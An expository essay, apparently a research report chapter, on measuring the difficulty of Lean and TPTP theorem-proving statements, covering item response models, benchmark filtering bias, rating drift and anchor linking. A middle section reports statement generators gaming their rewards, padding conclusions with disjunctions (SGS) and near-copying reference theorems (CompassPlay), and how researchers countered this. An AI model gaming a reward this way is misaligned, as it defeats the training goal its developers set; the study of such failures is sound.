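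A predictor trained on solved statements has no false ones among its training examples, so it might rate false statements as if they were true. The evaluator can test for this by including statements that provers have refuted, such as the 45 from MechGeo. If the predictor rates them as moderately difficult, its ratings for unsolved statements are valid only if those statements are true.

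## The circularity of defining difficulty by current provers

If a statement counts as hard because current provers fail on it, and a prover counts as strong because it proves hard statements, each definition depends on the other. Suppose an evaluator runs a panel of provers on 1,000 statements and labels the 200 with the lowest pass rates "hard". The panel would then do badly on hard statements by definition, whatever those statements were about. A predictor that reads only a statement's text has the same problem if its training labels came from that panel.

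### Difficulty relative to a population

Defining difficulty by current provers is circular, but this is harmless as long as the rating is reported with the provers used to produce it. If a prover succeeds on 3 of 128 attempts at a statement, that measurement stays true however other provers perform. Similarly, chess ratings come entirely from players' results against one another, yet they predict the results of games that nobody has played. *Easy2Hard-Bench* applies the same idea to chess puzzles and programming tasks, rating them by treating each person's attempt as a game between the person and the problem.

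Item response models likewise estimate abilities and difficulties from a single table of results. The estimates aren't true by definition, because the table contains far more results than the model has unknowns, and the model can fit them badly. With 12 provers and 1,000 statements, a one-parameter model uses 1,012 numbers to fit 12,000 pass rates.

Tests for people rest on the same principle. In classical test theory, a question's difficulty is the proportion of respondents who get it right, and nobody expects a figure for ten-year-olds to hold for engineers. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, apply this to language models. They rate each problem by the fraction of a chosen reference population of models that fail on it, as TPTP does with provers, and stress that the value depends on the population. On this view, a difficulty rating is incomplete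 unless it specifies the population.

The opposing view is that a rating needs a reference outside the results that produced it. School test designers can draw a random sample from a population that exists apart from the test, such as all the fifteen-year-olds in a country. A panel of provers is usually whatever the evaluators could get to run, so the share that fails doesn't estimate the failure rate of any larger group. Test designers also compare scores with outside evidence, such as later grades.

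The relative view is right about what a prover-based rating means, but most people who use one want more from it. A benchmark's hard section is meant for provers that weren't on the panel, and some readers will assume it is hard for people too. Even careful authors can slip between relative and intrinsic difficulty. Bao and colleagues describe their subject as "the intrinsic challenge posed by the problem", then warn in their limitations section against reading their measure as intrinsic or human difficulty.

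### How well model-based ratings match human ones

Bao and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on competition mathematics in ordinary language, using 500 problems from each of two collections, HARP and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) part of *Easy2Hard-Bench*. The rank correlation between the share of models that failed a problem and its human difficulty label was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on the AMC problems.

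A panel of eight models gives noisy ratings, so some of the low correlation with human labels is expected. Bao and colleagues split the panel into two groups of four, whose ratings correlated at 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on the AMC problems. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two full panels of eight would correlate at about 0.68 and 0.92. If the human labels are treated as exact, correcting for this noise raises the panel's correlations with them only to about 0.43 and 0.56. Most of the mismatch therefore seems real, unless the human labels are also very noisy.

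*Easy2Hard-Bench* compares ratings from a much larger population with human judgments. Its ratings for three existing datasets come from item response models fitted to the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. Fifty participants then looked at pairs of problems and chose the harder one in each, with five votes per pair and 100 pairs per dataset. The table shows how often the majority agreed with the ratings:

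| Dataset | Agreement with the majority of participants |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 94.2% |
| ARC, science questions | 73.7% |
| Winogrande, commonsense reasoning | 73.4% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. For comparison, the correlations of 0.354 and 0.535 in Bao and colleagues' test correspond to ordering roughly 62% and 69% of random pairs correctly. Even with thousands of models, the ratings for two of the three datasets disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of that disagreement is human uncertainty, since many participants said they found ARC and Winogrande pairs hard to rank. The high figure for GSM8K is also limited, because participants judged how hard the problems looked and no one measured whether they could solve them. The number of arithmetic steps in a school word problem is easy to see, and it may influence both the judgments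 and the models' error rates.

Neither comparison involved Lean, where the match could well be worse. For example, the human difficulty levels for MATH problems hardly tracked the pass rates of Lean provers. Even if a rating is a good guide to what provers can do, we could therefore learn little from it about how difficult people find a statement.

### Testing a rating on the panel's relatives

An evaluator can check a difficulty rating by testing whether provers fail more often on the statements rated as hard, but the check is circular if the same provers supplied the rating. Suppose eight provers each succeed or fail on every statement by coin toss, so no statement is harder than any other. The fraction of provers that fail on a statement will still correlate with each prover's failures at 1/√8, or about 0.35, because that prover's result is part of the fraction. With four provers, the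 correlation would be 0.5.

Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving a model out of the population whenever they compare the ratings with that model's behaviour. In the coin-toss example, the correlation would then drop to zero. But leaving out one model isn't enough if a closely related one remains, so it is safer to leave out the whole family. Bao and colleagues' population includes two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so the ratings used to study the smaller one still count the larger one's failures. The tests of miniF2F-Graded had the same problem, because two of the six models were related to the annotators.

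A result from Bao and colleagues suggests that difficulty is at least partly shared between models. They reworded each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning and recorded how often a model's answer changed. Answers changed more on problems that other models failed, with average correlations of 0.532 on HARP and 0.557 on the AMC problems. The correlations were still 0.423 and 0.550 among problems the model had answered correctly in their original form. An evaluator of Lean provers could similarly rename variables and reorder hypotheses to see how much of a failure is due to wording.

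### Keeping only the statements that one prover fails

Benchmark builders often want hard statements, and a quick way to get them is to run a good prover and discard everything it proves. Any later comparison that includes that prover is then biased against it. Suppose two provers, A and B, are equally able. Of 1,000 statements, 300 are easy for both and 300 are beyond both. On each of the other 400, each prover independently has a 50% chance of finding a proof within the budget.

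| Statements | Number | Proved by A | Not proved by A | Of those, proved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance for each | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Beyond both | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 |

Provers A and B each prove 500 of the 1,000 statements on average. If the benchmark consists of the 500 that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. If it consisted of the statements B failed instead, the scores would be reversed.

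In this example, rerunning A would fix the comparison, because A would prove about 100 of the 500 statements. But rerunning doesn't help when the provers have lasting strengths and weaknesses. Suppose each prover can always prove a particular 200 of the middle 400 statements and never the others, and the two sets have 100 statements in common. The numbers in the table stay the same, and A and B are still equally able over the full 1,000, but A now scores 0% on every rerun because the filter has kept exactly the statements that A can't prove.

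One example is the set of 1,346 problems that standard reinforcement learning, the baseline for SGS, never solved. The baseline's score on this set is zero by construction, as Bailey and colleagues note. SGS solved nearly a tenth of the set, but it had also generated 8 million proofs by then, compared with the baseline's 4 million. SGS can therefore solve problems that one run of the baseline missed, but a second run of the baseline would probably have solved some of them too. Their comparison on all 3,323 targets doesn't have this bias. On those targets, SGS's eventual solve rate, estimated from a fitted curve, was 7% higher than the baseline's.

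To build a hard benchmark for comparing provers A and B, an evaluator can filter statements with a third prover unrelated to both. The evaluator can also filter with A and B under the same rule, such as discarding every statement that either proves in more than half its attempts, and then score both on new attempts.

### Generators rewarded for low pass rates

The circularity is strongest when a model writes statements and its reward depends on how rarely a prover proves them. Training then pushes the model towards anything that lowers the pass rate, including features of the statements that have little to do with mathematics.

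*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains a single language model to both write statements and prove them. As conjecturer, the model reads a theorem with its proof and one lemma from that proof, then writes a related statement. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each new statement. The conjecturer then trains on "barely provable" statements, those with a pass rate above zero and at most 1/4, or 1 to 8 successes in 32 attempts. As the prover improves, statements must be harder to stay within this range.

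Besides using the pass rate, Dong and Ma require the proof to use the given lemma. To discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals, they divide the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and drop the 20% with the lowest ratios. They weight the remaining conjectures so that their topics resemble those of the unproved statements in the training set, because the conjecturer might otherwise come to generate a single kind of statement.

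Even so, some of the conjectures are odd. One from the last round of training is that, for natural numbers x and n with n > 1, dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma remark that the inequality isn't tight and that such a statement is unlikely to appear in any dataset.

As a training method, STP worked well. Over 48 rounds, the model generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, and it proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 machine-translated statements. The previous best was 13.2%, which another team had achieved with expert iteration, a method that repeatedly trains a prover on its own successful proofs. (The ceiling is well below 100%. When Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand, they found 13 to be unprovable.)

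A parallel experiment in Isabelle, another proof assistant, shows why barely provable statements help. At one point in training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the dataset's unproved statements succeeded, which left the prover almost nothing to learn from, but it proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. Defining difficulty by the current prover is an advantage here, because a training statement only has to be at the right level for the prover being trained.

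Bailey and colleagues designed SGS for longer training runs, where the weaknesses of such a reward have more time to appear. Their prover attempts each generated statement eight times. A statement's reward is zero if every attempt fails or if its solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded.

This reward doesn't favour the very hardest statements. If p is the true pass rate, and we ignore the 30% rule, the average reward works out to

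```
(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8
```

The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when the pass rate p is about 26%. A statement with a pass rate of 2% has an average reward of only 0.13, because it usually goes unproved. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the pass rate with the highest average reward would fall to about 11%. The generator's target difficulty therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the prover.

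When the reward depended only on the solve rate, the generator went wrong after about 4 million generated proofs. More than 80% of its statements came to have disjunctions ("A or B or C") as conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the target problems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. A disjunction could lower the pass rate without adding any deep mathematics. For example, if only one of ten alternatives is provable, a prover that picks one at random and proves the right one 80% of the time when it picks it has a pass rate of 8%.

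The full version of SGS multiplies the solve-rate reward by a score from a quality judge, which is a copy of the same base model with a little extra training. The judge rates how relevant the statement is to an unsolved target problem, whether it has redundant assumptions and how complex its conclusion is. With the judge, the generated statements stayed close to the target problems in their use of disjunctions and the length of their conclusions. This result is less impressive because the scoring rules give zero to any conclusion the judge rates as highly complex, such as a disjunction of unrelated clauses. Bailey and colleagues had developed these rules by reading generated statements from a long test run and penalising the flaws they found.

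The number of target problems solved is a better test, because it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. The fitted final solve rate was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points, so this 1.6-point gap is only modest evidence that the judge helps, although the version with the judge was ahead throughout training. The version without the judge also did much better than plain reinforcement learning, so its strange statements still had some training value.

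In another of their experiments, the generator wrote statements without seeing any target problem, and its reward again depended only on the solve rate. It produced many statements of suitable difficulty, but the prover solved no more targets than it did with plain reinforcement learning. A good pass rate was therefore not enough to make a statement useful for helping the prover solve the targets.

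Bailey and colleagues also compared SGS with STP, and SGS moved ahead after about a million generated proofs. The comparison may have a selection bias, because the first prover they used to remove easy problems from the targets was the published STP model. The effect is probably small, since both methods would have solved most of the removed problems and the comparison used a new STP training run. Filtering with a model trained with neither method would have ruled out this bias.

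*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a statement would help the prover. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which training would move the prover's parameters, for a proof of the new statement and for a reference proof. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is near 1 when training on either proof would change the prover in much the same way. The reward still depends on pass rates, because statements that the prover proves on every attempt or on none earn nothing, and neither do the easiest 30%.

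In the Lean experiment, the reference was the prover's own proof of the theorem the generator was working from. The generator took the shortcut of copying that theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible statements were near copies, and an audit found that many differed only in the names of variables and theorems. Multiplying the reward by a novelty measure kept the share of copies below 0.5% from round 60 onwards.

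On the same 3,323 targets that Bailey and colleagues used, the corrected version solved 2,031 after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward of 1 − s. A lead of 21 problems is small when each method was run only once. The difference in computation was larger. The corrected version reached the other method's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but we can't tell from a single run how much that saving would vary.

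This reward doesn't fully remove the circularity, because in Lean the reference is something the prover has already proved. *CompassPlay* also describes an experiment with an outside reference. A model trained on programming tasks, while the reference direction came from 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. The generator never saw those problems, so it couldn't copy them. Averaged over three runs, the model's accuracy was higher than with a difficulty reward, by 1.5 percentage points on programming tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests.

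Anyone who selects statements by pass rate faces a milder form of the same problem. Suppose that 1% of a large machine-written collection consists of padded statements, all with very low pass rates, and that 4% of the other statements have equally low ones for better reasons. If an evaluator keeps only the statements with very low pass rates, about a fifth of the selection will be padded.

### Evidence from outside the panel

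The most practical outside check uses provers of a different design. If the panel's provers all write a whole proof at once, the evaluator could test the rating against one that searches tactic by tactic, or against a classical prover connected to Lean. The result is easiest to interpret alongside the agreement between two halves of the panel. If the halves' pass rates correlate at 0.85 but the outside prover's pass rates correlate with the rating at only 0.4, much of the halves' agreement probably comes from their shared design. The evaluator should measure both correlations on each new collection, since Bao and colleagues' two groups agreed far better on one set of problems than on the other.

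An item response model allows a stricter test. The evaluator estimates the outside prover's ability from a random half of the statements, then uses the published difficulties to predict its pass rates on the other half. Where the predicted pass rate is 20%, the prover should succeed on about 20% of attempts. Ratings can put statements in the right order and still fail this test, and if they fail, they can't be used to compare provers that attempted different statements.

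Comparing ratings with human solving times would test whether the ratings also hold for people. Lean experts would try to prove a random sample of the statements under a time limit, and unfinished attempts would be recorded as censored. This is better evidence than asking experts which of two statements looks harder, but it is expensive, and small samples give imprecise estimates. With 50 statements, a correlation of 0.5 between ratings and times would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. A low correlation would rule out claims about human difficulty but would not make the ratings less useful for provers.

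If someone later proves a statement that provers rarely or never solved, the proof's length gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't involve counting failures. Lengths are comparable only if the proofs come from the same source or were shortened by the same procedure, because provers differ in how much they write. STP, for example, gives shorter proofs more weight in training. A short proof can also be hard to find, so finding one for a statement rated as hard doesn't prove the rating wrong. But a long statement with a very low pass rate and a two-line proof is worth checking, because it may be padded.

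Finally, checking whether later provers solve the easier-rated statements first can test panel ratings as well as text-based predictors. Training runs like those of Bailey and colleagues would make this quicker, because an evaluator could record the round in which the prover first solves each problem. The evaluator could then count how often the prover solves the easier-rated problem of a pair first, where chance would give 50%. The new prover must not have trained on the panel's proofs. Otherwise it would tend to solve the same statements first, and the rating would appear to predict an order that the training had produced.

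## How ratings age as provers improve

Later provers can test a rating, but they also make it outdated. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench in July 2024, the provers his team had tested could together prove only 1 of its 640 Lean statements. By August 2026, a commercial agent had proved all 672 statements in the enlarged collection. A pass-or-fail rating based on the 2024 provers would have put nearly every statement in the hardest grade, while one based on that agent would have put them all in the easiest, even though the mathematics had hardly changed.

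### Four causes of change

A pass rate can rise because provers get stronger, they get a larger budget, Mathlib gains a lemma or tactic, or a proof ends up in the training data. Some of these changes affect all the ratings at once, while others change which statements look harder.

In the one-parameter item response model, when a prover gains one unit of ability, every statement becomes one unit easier for it, so their order of difficulty stays the same. The pass rates rise by different amounts, for example from 2% to 5% on a hard statement and from 50% to 73% on a medium one. Real provers improve less evenly. Adding geometry tools, for example, will lower the ratings of geometry statements and leave the rest unchanged.

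Extra independent attempts preserve the difficulty ranking from one prover's pass rates, since they raise the chance of success on every statement the prover can prove at all. A higher token limit can change the ranking, because it only helps with statements whose proofs didn't fit before.

New lemmas and tactics tend to have the most uneven effects. A lemma may give one hard statement a one-line proof and leave similar statements as hard as they were. The first tests on *miniF2F* show how much the available tactics can matter. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) ran a search that used no language model and tried every tactic on a fixed list at each step. They took the list from earlier work and added four strong tactics, including `nlinarith`, which proves inequalities. The search proved 23 of the 244 test statements when allowed one step, 44 when allowed eight, and no more when allowed 128. Lean's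 built-in `tidy` tactic proved 13. The two searches differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the four tactics alone.

A tactic can also help some provers more than others. One miniF2F statement is that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. The tactic `nlinarith` can't prove this unaided, but GPT-f, an early language model prover from OpenAI, proved it in one line by giving `nlinarith` the fact that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative.

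A leaked proof affects only the rating of the statement it proves, and only for provers trained after the leak. Benchmark authors have handled this risk differently. Zheng and colleagues encouraged researchers to add the proofs they found to miniF2F, while Tsoukalas planned to keep proofs out of PutnamBench. ProofBench, a newer Lean benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks, uses 100 private problems for its leaderboard.

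*Pythagoras-Prover* checks for signs of leakage by rewriting miniF2F's test statements, for example by simplifying or generalising them. Every prover tested scored lower on the rewritten set. Memorised proofs could explain the drop, but so could the rewritten statements being harder than the originals.

New provers often arrive with larger budgets and a newer Mathlib, so published scores mix these causes. An evaluator can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

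| Cause | Typical effect on ratings | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger provers | Lowers most, some more than others | Old and new prover with the same budget and Mathlib |
| More attempts | Lowers all provable statements, in the same order for one prover | The first n attempts against all of them |
| New lemmas and tactics | Lowers a few sharply | One prover on the old and new Mathlib |
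| Leaked proofs | Lowers the leaked statements | Originals and reworded versions, for provers trained before and after the leak |

Comparisons across Mathlib versions need care because a new version may have renamed lemmas that an old prover uses. Some statements can then become harder for that prover even as others become easier.

### TPTP's record since 1997

TPTP has by far the longest record of ratings for unchanged problems. A TPTP rating is the fraction of contributing provers that fail on a problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) explains that TPTP saves each problem's rating history, so the release in which the rating dropped below 1.00 shows when a prover first solved it. The history can't show when provers first became able to solve a problem if they could already solve it when it entered the library.

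TPTP's *Progress in ATP Relative to Ratings* counts once-unsolved problems by the version that introduced them and the version in which a prover first solved them:

| Introduced in | Solved in v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 713 | 144 | 23 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Version 3 | – | 252 | 284 | 355 | 82 | 59 |
| Version 4 | – | – | 259 | 220 | 69 | 32 |
| Version 5 | – | – | – | 452 | 149 | 19 |
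| Version 6 | – | – | – | – | 232 | 64 |
| Version 7 | – | – | – | – | – | 29 |

Of the 620 problems from version 5 in this table, provers solved 73% during version 5 and 3% during version 7. But more of the version 3 problems were first solved two versions later than during version 3. So the age of an unsolved rating is a poor guide to how much longer it will last. The table leaves out problems that nobody has solved, and the versions lasted different lengths of time, so it doesn't give the yearly chance that a prover will solve an unsolved problem.

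The average rating of unchanged problems fell between 2010 and 2016, but not clearly between 2016 and 2023. TPTP's *Overview of the Empirical Assessment*, which covers releases from November 2015 to June 2023, describes stronger progress up to 2018, less from 2019 to 2022, and more in 2023. The possible reasons TPTP lists for the slower progress include that developers added breadth at the expense of depth, and that machine learning work concentrated on collections of similar problems.

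A prover that takes a new approach can raise the ratings of the problems it fails on, so the average rating can stay level even as provers as a group solve more problems.

Newer provers can also fail on problems that earlier ones solved. Of the 25,325 problems in the assessment, the provers of 2015 solved 19,762. Later provers had solved another 1,009 by 2023, for a total of 20,771, but the 2023 provers solved only 20,227 of these. They failed on the other 544.

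One way to handle such reversals is to let a rating fall but never rise. The TPTP term for the result is a monotonized rating. These ratings fell on average over the period, though not dramatically. The rule makes sense for a change from unsolved to solved, because a valid proof stays valid. For other changes it can be too optimistic, since it ignores any ability that newer provers have lost.

*Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) describes a logic problem, LCL038-1, whose rating has both risen and fallen. The prover OTTER solved it in about 11 hours in 1990. TPTP still rated it 1.00 in 1997, presumably because the provers used for that rating had much less time. Since then its rating has varied between 0.00 and 0.81. Older versions of E and Vampire, two of the strongest provers, solve it, but recent versions fail.

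### The record for Lean

The record for Lean is shorter and changes much faster. These are results on the 244 statements of miniF2F's test set:

| Year | Prover | Budget per statement | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tactic search without a language model | One search of 128 steps | 18.0% |
| 2021 | GPT-f | One search of 128 steps | 24.6% |
| 2021 | GPT-f | Eight searches of 128 steps | 29.2% |
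| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 32 attempts | 82.4% |
| 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 32 attempts | 86.1% |
| 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover-32B | Best reported result | 93.0% |

The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues and the others from *Pythagoras-Prover*, published in June 2026. The 93.0% is the highest reported score for an open model that doesn't correct its own proofs, and closed systems may well do better. The two rows with 32 attempts allow a fairly direct comparison of provers. Comparisons with 2021 are less direct because a search step isn't equivalent to a whole-proof attempt and researchers have since moved the statements to a newer version of Lean.

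Early in 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave 127 miniF2F theorems the maximum difficulty rating, and another model in the same study proved two of them. No one seems to have published a count of how many have been proved since then, but the totals allow a rough estimate.

Pythagoras-Prover-32B left about 17 of the 244 test statements unproved. The 127 theorems come from both the test and validation sets. The test set is harder on average, so it probably contains at least half of them, or about 64. Even if all 17 failures were among those 64, the prover probably proved at least 47 of the 127, assuming that both teams used equivalent versions of the statements. The maximum rating now seems to cover theorems that a current open prover can prove as well as some that it can't.

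PutnamBench changed even faster. *PutnamBench* (2024) describes the original 640 theorems as hand-formalized, and the collection later grew to 660 and then 672. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) reported 213 proofs for the best of several setups with general-purpose coding agents. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) gives the previous best on the official leaderboard as 462 of 660, by a system called Hilbert, and reports 637 of 672 for the company's own agent, Aleph. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) continues the series:

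| Date | Prover | Solved | Budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All provers tested at launch | 1 of 640 | Varied |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $54 per solution on average, $377 at most |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $68 on average, $1,012 at most |
| June 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover | 93 of 672 | Best reported result |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | $74 on average, $1,469 at most |

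Pythagoras-Prover scored 93 five months after Aleph scored 668, so a date alone is a poor guide to how hard a statement was for provers at the time. The panel of provers and the budget matter at least as much.

The causes are also hard to separate for Aleph's last four problems. In the August run, Logical Intelligence gave each problem a limit of $100, retried the failures with limits of $300 and $1,000, and then allowed another $500 for the last few. The agent may also have improved since January, and some of the statements had changed. Aleph had found counterexamples to 15 of them by the time of the January result, according to Logical Intelligence. By August, the PutnamBench maintainers had accepted corrections to 28. Failures on the old version of a corrected statement were attempts to prove a different theorem, so a new rating shouldn't include them.

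Aleph solved all 672 problems, so success no longer separates them, but the resources it used still do. The cost per problem ranged from $0.09 to $1,468.74, and the number of calls to Lean from 4 to 37,061. These are the developer's own figures from a single pass through the budget stages, so they would probably vary if the company repeated the run.

A third record comes from Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems. Most of its problems have known informal proofs. The organisers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the set at launch, and they usually dropped any problem that the prover Aristotle could solve with a single query. Lean reports that the leading entry, Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems by September 2026. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a result in geometry that mathematicians proved only recently. The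 leaderboard ranks entries by how many problems they solved, so two entries with the same score may have used very different budgets.

### Re-rating with anchor statements

The most thorough way to update ratings is to run a new panel of provers on every statement. TPTP's maintainers run all the current provers available to them on all its problems, and by 2024 they had collected more than a million results. Doing the same for a million Lean statements, with many attempts by each prover, would be very expensive.

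It takes less compute to have the new panel attempt only the new statements and a sample of old ones. The statements that both panels attempt, called anchors, are necessary because an item response model's scale has no natural zero. If each panel's average ability is set to zero, a stronger panel will make the same statements look easier, and the provers' scores won't show that they have improved.

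Suppose three anchors had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and have −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the new one. Each is 0.5 lower, so we add 0.5 to every new difficulty and ability to convert it to the old scale. A new statement with a difficulty of 3 becomes 3.5. An average prover on the new panel moves from 0 to 0.5, half a unit above the average prover on the old panel.

The two-parameter model also needs a common unit. If the anchors came out at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the new scale would have units twice as large. We would multiply the new difficulties and abilities by 2 and add 1, then halve the discriminations to keep the predicted pass rates the same.

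Now suppose Mathlib gains a lemma that proves the third anchor almost immediately, and its new difficulty is −3.5 instead of 1.5:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.5 | 5.5 |

One statement's lemma has raised the average difference to 2.17. Adding that to the new scale would give the new statement a difficulty of 5.17 instead of 3.5 and overrate every new prover by 1.67 units.

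To detect the problem, we compare each anchor's difference with the median, which is still 0.5. The third anchor's difference is 5 units away, so we drop that anchor from the scale alignment and average the other two differences. If a new prover's pass rate on the dropped anchor falls back when it uses the old Mathlib, the update is the likely cause. The statement still keeps its new rating, adjusted by the same 0.5 to −3, because it has become easy to prove with the new library.

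With real data the differences are noisy. In an earlier example, three provers with individual quirks gave a difficulty estimate with a standard error of about 0.75. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 1.1, so a gap of 5 units is clearly more than noise, but a gap of 1.5 could be noise. The three anchors used here to explain the method are too few to use in practice. With 20 sound anchors, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.24.

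Looking for outliers also fails if all the anchors drift together. Suppose every anchor comes from a public benchmark whose proofs have leaked, and the leak makes each anchor one unit easier for a new panel of provers that is otherwise no stronger than the old one. All the anchors shift by the same amount, so none is an outlier. The link then overestimates the new provers' ability by one unit and rates every new, unleaked statement one unit too hard. Including some private anchors would reveal the error, because they would not show this shift.

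### When every anchor is too easy

Linking also fails when the new panel proves every anchor on every attempt, because the best estimate of each anchor's new difficulty is then minus infinity.

With 128 successes in 128 attempts, the pass rate is at least 97.7% with 95% confidence. For a prover with an ability of 0 on the new scale, the anchor's difficulty is therefore below about −3.7. If its old difficulty was 2, the scales differ by at least 5.7, but these attempts can't put an upper limit on the difference.

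A prior would make the estimates finite. But the three anchors in the example have identical records, so it would give them all the same new difficulty, even though their old difficulties were 0, 1 and 2. Adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't help. Aleph's August run would have this problem if an evaluator recorded only whether each statement was proved within the budget, because all 672 statements would then have perfect records.

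The best protection is to replace anchors before they become this easy. Each new panel and the one before it should share some statements that both prove on some attempts but not all. But errors build up as more panels are linked this way. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.24, four links have a combined standard error of 0.48.

An evaluator can also keep an old prover and run it on the new statements with its original settings and library. Its ability on the old scale is known, so it can replace anchors as the link between the old and new ratings. This works only for statements that the old prover sometimes proves and that compile in the old library. The evaluator also needs access to the prover, which is easier to guarantee with an open model than with a commercial service that may withdraw or change it.

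### What to record with a rating

Evaluators can re-rate or link statements only if the original results contain enough detail. A useful record, with invented values, could look like this:

```
statement    alphaOpen_inter, second revision, exact text attached
date         1 October 2026
versions     Lean 4.27.0, exact Mathlib commit attached
prover A     128 attempts, 3 successes, 16,384 tokens per attempt
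prover B     128 attempts, 41 successes, 8,192 tokens per attempt
settings     prompts, temperatures, time limits and model versions attached
difficulty   2.4 on the 2025 scale, linked with 24 anchors
```

The exact text of a statement matters because benchmark maintainers correct statements and small choices in wording can change the task. Trishul Lab's *PutnamBench* notes that including the answer in a theorem can make a problem drastically easier, since finding the answer may be the hardest part. PutnamBench therefore lets provers attempt such problems with or without the answer, and each version needs its own rating.

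The record should list the number of attempts and successes for each prover. A later evaluator can then leave out a prover, fit a different model or choose another k for pass@k, which the final difficulty rating alone would not allow. Training cut-off dates are also worth adding where developers publish them, because they help show whether a prover could have seen a leaked proof.

When the prover is an agent, the record has to define what counts as an attempt. In a January 2026 discussion with Xue (2026) on the Lean community's forum, one participant noted that the k in pass@k is no longer well defined when a model can compile, read the errors and revise before it submits a proof. The record should count complete runs, including failed ones, and give the tokens, time and Lean calls each run used.

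Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* provides part of such a record. It gives the Lean version as 4.21.0 and reports that the proof of problem A1 took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens. It also separates the eight problems solved by the end of the competition from the four solved in the following days.
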